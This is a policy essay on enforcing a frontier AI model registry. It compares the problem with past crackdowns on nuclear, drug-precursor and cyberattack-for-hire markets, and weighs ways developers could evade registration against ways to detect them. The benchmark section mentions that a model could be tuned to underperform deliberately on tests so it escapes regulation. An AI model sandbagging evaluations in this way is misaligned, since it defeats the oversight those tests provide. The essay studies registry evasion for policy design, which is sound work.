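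The Khan network's foreign sales lasted about 16 years, and intelligence agencies did more than prosecutors to end them. The CIA recruited Tinner as an informant, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port, where they removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, renounced its weapons programme that December and gave inspectors documents that helped them identify the suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

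Few of those involved spent long in prison after a conviction:

- Musharraf pardoned Khan the day after his confession, and Pakistan kept him under house arrest until 2009.
- Malaysia detained Tahir without trial for about four years.
- A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, an engineer, to five and a half years in 2008, but he did not return to prison because the court counted the time he had already spent in custody.
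- A South African court gave Gerhard Wisser, a businessman, an 18-year sentence and suspended all of it.
- A Swiss court sentenced Tinner and his brother Marco in 2012 to 50 and 41 months, about as long as each had already spent in custody.

Even so, no comparable supplier of whole enrichment plants has come to light since. This may be because very few people had the designs, contacts and engineering experience, so breaking up one group removed most of the supply. Deterrence is a less likely explanation, because the sentences were light.

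Enforcement came too late to stop some of Khan's customers. Iran built thousands of centrifuges based on his designs, and North Korea showed American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010. Libya also had drawings but never got a plant running, because it lacked critical parts and people who could make them. The designs were easy to copy. Swiss investigators found digital designs for nuclear weapons on the Tinners' computers, and international inspectors could not be sure that nobody else had kept a copy.

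### Methamphetamine ingredients

Methamphetamine producers in the 1990s mostly started from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold and asthma remedies. Making the drug uses up these chemicals, so producers have to keep buying more. Only nine factories in the world made the two chemicals, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarised an investigation by the *Oregonian* newspaper.

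A 1993 registration law helped American officials control the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. It ended an exemption that had let distributors sell some ephedrine products without keeping records, and it allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to refuse or revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug in the United States.

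Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used this action to measure what happens when a drug market suddenly loses much of its supply. They compared monthly records from before and after the shutdown, mostly from California, including the prices and purity of drugs that agents bought, hospital admissions, and drug tests of people under arrest. They had no similar market unaffected by the shutdown for comparison, so the case for cause and effect depends on the timing and size of the changes, which make coincidence unlikely.

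The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, treatment admissions by 35 per cent, and the share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine by 55 per cent. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

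The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Annual statistics would have hidden much of this. In the national figures that Caulkins and Reuter collected, the average price of a pure gram rose 59 per cent, from $160 in 1994 to $254 in 1995.

Action against a supplier so far up the chain does not usually have such a large effect. The price of the drug tripled because producers temporarily could not get enough of the ingredients at any ordinary price. Higher ingredient prices alone would not have tripled it, since the ingredients made up a small part of the street price. The effect faded when producers found other sources, including pseudoephedrine tablets, which were still easy to buy.

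State governments later restricted sales of those tablets. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that introduced the rules at different times and estimated that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug, although fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste.

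Methamphetamine production also moved abroad. This was a clear case of displacement, in which an illegal activity shifts to another place, seller or method after enforcement. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that American production fell by 56 per cent between 2010 and 2015, while Mexico became the main supplier. The price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015. The controls had worked against domestic laboratories, but American users ended up with a cheaper and purer drug.

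### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The seller's machines carry out every attack, so customers are left without a working attack tool when their booter closes.

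*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured how police action had affected this market. The researchers counted weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 using decoy servers that attackers tried to recruit. They then built a statistical model of the normal trend and seasonal pattern, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the modelled level, and compared those periods with known events. The table adds later results from *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

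| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | Down 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018, alongside other events | Down 40% | 8 weeks |
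| FBI seizure of 15 domains and three arrests, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| Seizure of 49 domains and several arrests, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Seizure of 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | None |

Because Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then looked for events to explain them, some of the matches could be coincidences. They think court cases had no consistent effect. The man in the vDOS case received a suspended sentence, yet attacks fell. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, to 24 months in custody, later reduced to 21, but the model shows no significant drop in attacks.

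Closing many sellers at once worked better than closing one. The forum's decision had the longest-lasting effect, probably because it removed the place where customers compared booters and found new ones, so searching took longer. Nobody had to prosecute each seller. A telephone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent prompted the decision.

Payment companies could also disrupt booters more than their share of the market might suggest. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable.

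The December 2022 operation was much bigger than the one in 2018, taking down 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same web address. The replacements attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals. Attacks recovered anyway, mainly because new small booters opened and the two largest had survived. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the initial drop in attacks may also have been an ordinary Christmas lull.

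A second operation five months later achieved almost nothing. All 11 booters that police seized came back, and those that had been through the first operation set up their new addresses faster. The booters also relied less on American companies, with 69 per cent of the seized domains registered in the United States, down from 88 per cent in the first operation. The first operation may have driven out the least committed sellers and left those who were prepared for another.

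After the 2018 operation, the decoy servers recorded a long pause in the growth of attacks, but the booters' own counters showed attacks rising again from March 2019. Collier and colleagues think sellers were moving to a kind of attack that the decoys could not detect. The ten-week figure may therefore overstate how long the operation reduced attacks of all kinds.

The cheapest measure was among the most effective. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while the number on American targets grew faster than before. Growth resumed in Britain within a few months of the campaign's end. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

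Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts worked more by correcting a widespread belief that using a booter was essentially legal than by making punishment seem more likely. In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, to make customers distrust sellers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that customers who know about the fake sites have to wonder whether the police run the next one they find. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive soon after their peak, so their direct effect was probably small.

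### Which markets resemble AI

| Market | Number of suppliers | Cost of copying | Need for continuing service | Effect of enforcement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge technology | One known network selling nearly complete plants | Low for drawings, very high for working machines | High until the buyer can make its own parts | Ended the network and Libya's programme, but not Iran's or North Korea's | No comparable seller known since 2004 |
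| Methamphetamine ingredients | Two with over half of the American supply | High, since each batch needs more chemicals | Constant resupply | Price tripled; hospital admissions halved | 4 months for price; up to about 18 for admissions |
| Attacks for hire | Dozens, with a few large ones | Low, since software has leaked and web addresses are cheap | Every attack runs on the seller's machines | Usually a fall of 20 to 40% | Mostly 3 to 13 weeks; none in May 2023 |

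Rented access to an AI model most resembles a cyberattack service. The customer depends on the seller for each request, and a seller who is shut down can reopen under a new name within days. Closing one reseller at a time would likely reduce the trade for only a few weeks. Closing the forums and shops where resellers advertise, or telling customers plainly that the service is illegal, would probably do more.

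The trade in AI access usually depends on a lawful developer, a weakness that booters mostly lack. Like the ephedrine suppliers, the developer is easy to identify and hard to replace, and it has a business to lose. If it cut off a large network of resellers, customers might face a shortage until the resellers found new accounts or another model. Resellers offer discounts, which suggests that enforcement has not yet raised their costs much.

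The comparison changes if a developer itself sells an unregistered model from abroad. The developer then runs the service on its own servers, and nobody upstream can switch off the model. American officials could still act against payment companies, cloud providers and business customers within their reach, but the developer would be much like the booters that survived by keeping their infrastructure outside the United States.

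Leaked weights most resemble Khan's drawings, because arresting the supplier does not recover the copies. Libya could do little with its drawings without precision parts and years of engineering, whereas anyone with enough suitable computers can run a leaked model.

The Mirai software is a closer digital comparison. It took control of poorly protected devices, such as internet-connected cameras, and used them to attack websites. On 30 September 2016, one of its authors published the source code on HackForums. Three weeks later, attackers using Mirai disrupted Twitter, Netflix and other large sites by attacking Dyn, a company that helped direct their traffic. Courts later sentenced Mirai's three authors, but this did not remove the copies of the code.

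Collier and colleagues report that the code's author apparently published it because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Someone holding stolen weights might publish them for the same reason, since possessing a file that thousands of people have downloaded is weaker evidence of theft. Investigators who find a thief before the weights spread therefore have good reason to seize every copy they can before the suspect learns of the investigation.

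## How a model registry can be evaded and how evasion is detected

Police can act against an unregistered model only if the law required its registration and somebody notices it. Some developers can lawfully avoid a registry by staying outside its definitions. Criminal penalties won't change what they do, so legislators can reach them only by rewriting the definitions. Others break the law in secret, and catching them depends on who can see the chips, money and employees that a frontier model needs.

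### Ways to avoid registration

| Method | Who could use it | Main cost | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying under the threshold | Developers that can get the abilities they want with less training compute | A slightly weaker model, or more computing for each answer | Lawful if the count is honest |
| Filing false information | Registered developers | Little money, but several employees have to keep quiet | Unlawful |
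| Using a model only inside the firm | Developers that can profit from a model without selling it | Lost sales | Outside the 2024 registry plan; a large developer must still register in New York |
| Moving abroad | Developers with few assets or customers at home | Relocation, and lost customers if buyers must check the register | Lawful if the developer leaves the market; unlawful if it keeps selling there when it should register |
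| Releasing or downloading open weights | Publishers anywhere, and users with enough hardware | The publisher gives up control; the user pays for hardware | A publisher must register if the law covers it; a New York downloader need not |

A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. For most language models,

C ≈ 6ND

where:

- C is the training compute, in operations;
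- N is the number of weights the model uses for each token;
- D is the number of tokens it is trained on.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is what Meta reported. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could use 10 per cent less data and finish just under New York's threshold, probably with a model that is only slightly worse. Nvidia did much the same with its chips for China. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulator then has to decide whether such a change defeats the rule or achieves its purpose, since the developer may have built a less risky system.

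The formula would also help a registry detect false filings. Hadfield proposes that developers disclose the number of weights, the quantity of data and the compute, so a developer that understated one figure would have to adjust the others to match. The check is rough because it leaves out later training by other methods, and it does not show where the data came from.

New York's final RAISE Act, as published by the State Legislature, lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The original version gave the Attorney General access to the full safety protocol on request. The final text has no such clause, although the Attorney General could probably subpoena the document in an investigation.

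A company might also keep a model to itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The 2024 plan by McKernon and colleagues requires registration before public deployment, so this developer would never have to register. New York's filing duty would cover the developer if it is large, because the duty applies to developing or operating a model as well as deploying one. But the developer would not have to publish a transparency report, since the final Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The state legislature's original bill counted most of a developer's own use as deployment.

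New York's law would still cover a developer that moved to London but kept its New York customers, because it applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. But collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult. New York has no equivalent of Hadfield's verification duty, which would avoid this problem.

### What a threshold can measure

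Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can identify the right models to register. If the law covers models with dangerous capabilities, officials need a way to measure those capabilities, and researchers have not agreed on one. A model's capabilities can also change after its release as users fine-tune it, find better prompts or connect it to other software, so a model that officials cleared might later have dangerous capabilities.

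Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can misrepresent a model's abilities. The Center for AI Policy once proposed a threshold that included a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A model may do well on such a test because the questions were in its training data. A developer that wanted to avoid registration could also adjust a model to do badly on the test without losing its abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to run a test if a dangerous result would bring them under regulation.

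Compute thresholds are more objective, but they track ability less well than they used to. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Such models do better with more computing power per question, and that power doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini, a smaller version, was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also ask whether a hundred small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing to train.

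Hadfield replies that the threshold can move, and that a mismatch between the threshold and a model's danger matters less under her plan than under a licensing law. But it is hard to know which way to move it. Guha and colleagues expect regulators to keep lowering the threshold as small models improve. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even a fixed threshold covers more and more companies as computing gets cheaper, and lowering it would cover still more. New York's office cannot easily adjust the threshold, because the statute sets it at 10^26. The office can recommend changes in its annual reports, which start in 2028, but the legislature would have to pass them.

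Which operations count toward a threshold can also be disputed. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data with an older model. The new model exceeds New York's threshold only if both count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar doubts about failed training runs that have to restart, and about models that keep learning after release. A regulator can settle such questions with detailed rules, but until it does, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer knew its model was covered.

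Guha and colleagues' concern about staff is easier to answer. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the budget does not depend entirely on general taxes. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping related models into families and keeping full records only for the most capable ones, which would reduce the number of filings to check. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their safety tests in advance, including the data and scoring method, as medical researchers register trials, so that a developer could not run ten tests and report only the best one. Even with these measures, a state office may still be unable to hire people who would recognise a false claim about a frontier model, since AI companies pay such people far more.

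### Distillation below the threshold

Distillation weakens a compute threshold because the original developer has already done most of the computation. Guha and colleagues cite Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 for under $600 by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. But Alpaca is weak evidence that small models can match the frontier. Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that models trained this way picked up the original model's style but closed little of the gap in knowledge and reasoning.

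Distilling a reasoning model seems to work better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of problems from a difficult mathematics exam, against 63.6 per cent for o1-mini. If the examples contained about 6.4 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate for a similar stage of R1's training, one pass over them took about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of New York's threshold. Including Alibaba's original training of the Qwen model would bring the total to only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

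New York's original rule covered a distilled model only if it had similar capabilities to the larger model and its final training run cost more than $5 million. An amendment removed this rule, followed California's definition, and dropped a $100 million cost test for other frontier models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The deleted rule would have done little against a small distiller. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the Qwen model would have cost a few thousand dollars in rented computing, far below the rule's $5 million threshold. The original bill also applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The rule would therefore mainly have covered large developers' cheaper versions of their own best models, and those developers will usually have to register under the final law anyway because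 of their larger models.

The original bill also required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of serious harm. The final Act omits this from its list of what a safety framework must cover. Such a test would have made developers consider distillation by others, including campaigns of the kind Anthropic has reported.

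### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would focus regulation on frontier AI companies much more than on particular models. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

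This approach avoids several of the difficulties above, because nobody has to count operations or decide when a modified model has become a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. The approach would also cover the company's internal models and risks that do not come from a model, such as careless handling of secret algorithms that a foreign government might steal.

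A company might split into smaller ones to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that such a split would be obvious in so small an industry. New York's law already combines affiliates' revenue. A spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, which New York's revenue test misses.

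Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal deals well with evasion by large companies but poorly with cheap models, because it would not cover a developer that spent $300 million on research and published a very capable model. They accept that if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest developers, regulating those developers will still be necessary but no longer enough, and they write that they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem.

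### Open-weight models

Hadfield noted that even companies that publish some weights, such as Mistral, keep their most advanced models private. She also claimed that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. Llama 3.1's training compute had already made that claim doubtful, and it is now hard to defend by number of weights as well. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, but the most widely repeated estimate is about 1.8 trillion weights.

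Her claim holds up better for the training compute of newer models, many of which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each one. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh of outside estimates for GPT-4 and 3 per cent of New York's threshold. Kimi K3 would have to use about 560 billion weights for each token, a fifth of its total, to reach that threshold with 30 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 may well be below the threshold, though heavy use of other training methods could raise its training compute.

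The abilities of open models matter more than their size, and those abilities are now close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and other practical tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its recent growth.

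The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the lag would be nearer eight months. The newsletter Interconnects says the gap on the same index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1, but cautions that the index tests models in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

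The lag also depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which are among the capabilities a government would most want to control. By any of these estimates, if a registry suspended a dangerous closed model, people could probably download something similar within a year.

Publishing a model's weights counts as "deploying" it under New York's final Act, because the definition includes making a model available to others for copying. A large developer that publishes a model above the threshold would therefore have to register. A smaller developer, or one whose model is below the threshold, would not, though the same model could come from either kind of developer. The Act also mostly excludes people who modify the model afterwards. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used,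 or intends to use", so a programmer who downloads a registered model and removes its safety training probably does not qualify.

A legislature could extend the duty to everyone who holds a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan say strict controls on use and possession might conceivably be needed if very dangerous abilities became widespread. But they say such controls would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against misuse, partly with the help of frontier models.

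### Finding a large training run

Training a model above New York's threshold of 10^26 operations is hard to hide. Reaching it would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips almost four months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $139 million. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 35 megawatts, as much as a small town.

A cloud company can tell how many chips a customer is using, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could rely on these companies to identify and report large training runs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identity and report some of the large models those customers trained. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when President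 Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement.

Identity checks often fail even where the law has long required them. In an experiment published as *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed about 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. Cloud companies may check an order worth $139 million more carefully than these firms checked a small one. But a front company can have genuine documents, as some chip smugglers did, and a developer could divide the work between several cloud companies so that none saw a large run. A government would need to combine the companies' records to detect this.

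Developers that own their chips don't need a cloud company. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips should occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could check a random sample of chips for undeclared training. The chance of finding at least one chip from a secret run is

1 − (1 − f)^n

where:

- f is the share of all chips that took part in the run;
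- n is the number of chips inspected.

If a country had a million suitable chips and a secret run used 25,000 of them, inspecting about 120 would give a 95 per cent chance of discovery. But the calculation assumes, among other things, that the list of chips is complete and that owners cannot tamper with the chips' records. Chips on sale today do not keep such records, and smuggled ones would not be on the list.

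Electricity records require less cooperation from the owner. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists them among ten ways of checking compliance with an international agreement. A utility would notice a new customer using 35 megawatts, but it could not tell from the meter whether the customer was training an unregistered model, running a registered one or mining Bitcoin. Electricity records are therefore more useful for finding undeclared data centres than undeclared models.

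### Employees and payments

Employees can report evasion that meters don't detect, such as a false filing or a model kept inside the firm. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare employees can often claim a share of what the government recovers, because the government pays for so much medical treatment. The gap suggests that rewards encourage reporting, although the industries differ in other ways too.

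New York's Act offers informants no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, if those penalties exceed $1 million. The penalty for a first violation of New York's Act cannot exceed $1 million, so an informant would receive nothing under the same rule. Without that minimum, an informant could receive at most $300,000. Some employees of AI companies would risk losing their careers and shares worth millions. If rewards were a percentage of fines, larger fines would improve detection as well as deterrence. Alternatively, the state could pay a fixed reward.

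Informants and auditors still miss a great deal. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate draws on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. A secret frontier model would involve more people than many frauds do, which might make detection more likely, but nobody has measured the detection rate for such models.

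Payment records help most against people who sell access. A bank may notice that a small company receives thousands of subscription payments and pays a large cloud bill. The bank can report this to the government, but law enforcement rarely follows up with the bank. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about the suspicious activity they reported in 2017. At a typical bank that kept track, about 4 per cent of the reports prompted a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Officials may use a report without contacting the bank, so the rest were not necessarily false alarms. Sellers who take cryptocurrency avoid the bank's checks until they convert it to ordinary money, although investigators can often trace the transfers.

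### Identifying the model behind a service

Investigators can question a suspicious service and compare its answers with those of known models. *LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, describes a tool that identified 42 versions of language models with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using as few as eight questions. Such tools can expose a reseller that falsely claims to offer its own model or secretly substitutes a cheaper one.

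It is harder to tell whether a service runs exactly the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that typically detected 77 per cent of altered models from about ten answers to each question, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. These differences do not prove cheating, because compressing a model to run more cheaply also changes its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) reports that such tests become much less reliable when a seller makes subtle changes or uses the genuine model for only some requests.

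When violations are rare, even a test with a small error rate can flag more lawful services than unlawful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services run an unregistered model, and a test flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It would flag nine or ten unlawful services and about 50 lawful ones, so about five in six flagged services would be lawful. The test would be a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate, but its results would not be enough to convict anyone.

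These tools also need a known model to compare with. They might show that a service does not match anything on the register, but they cannot show that the model behind it took more than 10^26 operations to train. A small, lawful model that nobody has catalogued would also fail to match. Prosecutors would still need the developer's records or a witness to prove that the model behind the service had to be registered.

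### Models on private hardware

Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. Compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, Kimi K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Two servers with eight H200 chips each have enough memory for that and draw about 20 kilowatts, well under a thousandth of the power in the training example. A large company could put them in an existing server room without anyone outside noticing.

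Once someone runs downloaded weights this way, most of the methods above fail:

- Cloud companies have no customer to check.
- Electricity records show nothing unusual.
- Chip records may show who bought the servers, but not which model runs on them.
- Payment records stop at the purchase of the hardware, unless the owner sells access to others.
- Identification tests require an investigator to send the model questions, which a private owner has no reason to allow.

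Employees may report an unregistered model that a business is running. A person who runs a smaller model alone at home has no colleagues to report it, and the police could find the model only by searching the computer. They would normally need a warrant for that search, and they would need some evidence beforehand to get one.

The developer may be the first to know that its weights have been stolen. New York's original bill would have required a large developer to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft provided evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Under the final Act, the theft itself is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then others may have made many copies.

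## The argument for enforcement when evasion is possible

Once someone is running an unregistered model on their own machines, the police have little chance of finding it. Advocates of registration therefore need a reason to enforce a law that some people will break without consequence. Hadfield and colleagues gave parts of one in 2023 but did not set it out step by step. A complete version needs five premises:

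1. The right test of a law is how much harm it prevents, not whether anyone breaks it.
2. Most of the money and demand for frontier models comes from buyers who will obey the law.
3. Sellers who lose those buyers can offer only a smaller, more expensive and worse supply of illicit models.
4. Evading registration marks people out for investigation and gives prosecutors a charge they can prove.
5. These gains are worth more than the law costs.

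Hadfield and colleagues explicitly hold that evasion marks people out for scrutiny, and they expect most compliance to come from people who mean no harm. In her later paper, Hadfield adds that a duty on commercial buyers would give developers a market incentive to register, and that the disclosures should ideally not be a major burden on developers of any size. The rest of the argument is reconstructed, because neither proposal includes a test for when a law is worth having, a prediction of what illicit models would cost, or a claim that prosecutors could easily prove a missing registration. Without these, the proposals offer only a partial answer to the objection that a black market would defeat them.

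### Counting harm instead of violations

Burglary persists in every country despite laws against it, but hardly anyone concludes that those laws are useless, because there would presumably be far more burglary without them. Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, applies similar reasoning to AI models in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023). He wants to ban the distribution of unregistered models above a threshold, and argues that governments cannot rid the world of nuclear weapons but should still keep them in as few hands as possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes registering AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), likewise notes that existing registration schemes do not prevent every harm that follows registration.

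Harris's comparison also suggests an objection. A government can tolerate thousands of burglaries a year, but not even one stolen nuclear weapon. If a single user of an AI model could cause a catastrophe, whether anyone breaks the law would matter much more than how many people do.

The premise still holds despite this objection, because a law that makes a catastrophe less likely prevents harm on average. But a law with 95 per cent compliance does not necessarily prevent 95 per cent of the harm, because the share it prevents depends on who the other 5 per cent are.

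The argument for enforcement also depends on how registration reduces the danger from a model. Registration prevents harm mainly when officials learn something from it and act, for instance by suspending the model. Filing a form does not make a model safer, and a fraudster can use a registered model as easily as an unregistered one. The most important illicit trade would therefore be in models that the registry had suspended, or that developers had hidden because they expected a suspension.

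### Buyers who comply and buyers who remain

In the talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, Hadfield responds to the objection that governments are too weak to stop anybody. She points out that private companies competing in a market have made the big advances in frontier AI. Those companies need paying customers, so a rule that banks, hospitals and large employers obey can influence the AI companies even if criminals ignore it.

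In 2023 Harris thought that only a few groups, mostly the militaries and intelligence agencies of rich countries, could afford to train highly capable models. The hundreds or thousands of other dangerous organisations, including criminal syndicates and terrorist groups, would have to use models that somebody else had trained. Their access therefore depends on what developers sell, publish or fail to protect.

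But harmless buyers do not always comply. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) finds that academic demand helped create the shadow market in model access. Many researchers work in countries where American developers do not sell, and official prices can be too high for students. These buyers would probably prefer a lawful service if they could get one, so a government that wants to keep the illicit market small has to consider price and availability as well as punishment.

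A more serious difficulty is that enforcement may deter only people who were never going to hurt anyone. The residual buyers, who go on buying anyway, may include nearly all the dangerous ones. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If n users each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 illicit users. Without enforcement, the expected number of disasters is one in both cases, but the risk is spread evenly across users in the first case and concentrated in ten people in the second.

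| Who carries the risk | Whom enforcement deters | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users, 0.1% each | Nobody | 63% |
| All 1,000 users, 0.1% each | 900 users | 9.5% |
| Ten users, 10% each; the rest none | Nobody | 65% |
| Ten users, 10% each; the rest none | 900 harmless users | 65% |
| Ten users, 10% each; the rest none | 900 harmless users and five dangerous ones | 41% |
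| Ten users, 10% each; the rest none | Each user with 90% probability, dangerous or not | 10% |

*Law at the Speed of AI* claims that its scheme reduces harm more as the proportion of registered agents rises. For AI models, this would be roughly true if risk were spread evenly across users, but it could be badly wrong if a few users accounted for most of the risk. Deterring 900 people can nearly eliminate the danger or have no direct effect on it, depending on how much of the risk those people account for.

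The last row shows that enforcement can still work when risk is concentrated. If dangerous users are as easy to deter as everyone else, the chance of disaster falls to about 10 per cent. The objection holds only to the extent that dangerous users are harder to deter. Some clearly are, such as a terrorist who expects to die or a state-backed group whose government protects it. Others may lack the skill or patience to find an illicit supplier. Nobody has measured how many dangerous users fall into each group, so the effect could lie anywhere between the extremes in the table.

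### Fraud and other frequent harms

Partial enforcement is easiest to justify for harms that happen often and do limited damage each time. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use unregistered models and each steals $20,000 a year, a total of $20 million. If enforcement costs $5 million a year and makes 600 of them give up, it prevents $12 million of fraud a year, even though it doesn't help the victims of the other 400. Those victims' losses don't justify dropping enforcement and letting the 600 resume.

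Enforcement is useful even if the deterrence wears off. Police operations against cyberattack services mostly reduced attacks for only weeks, but preventing attacks during that time was still a gain.

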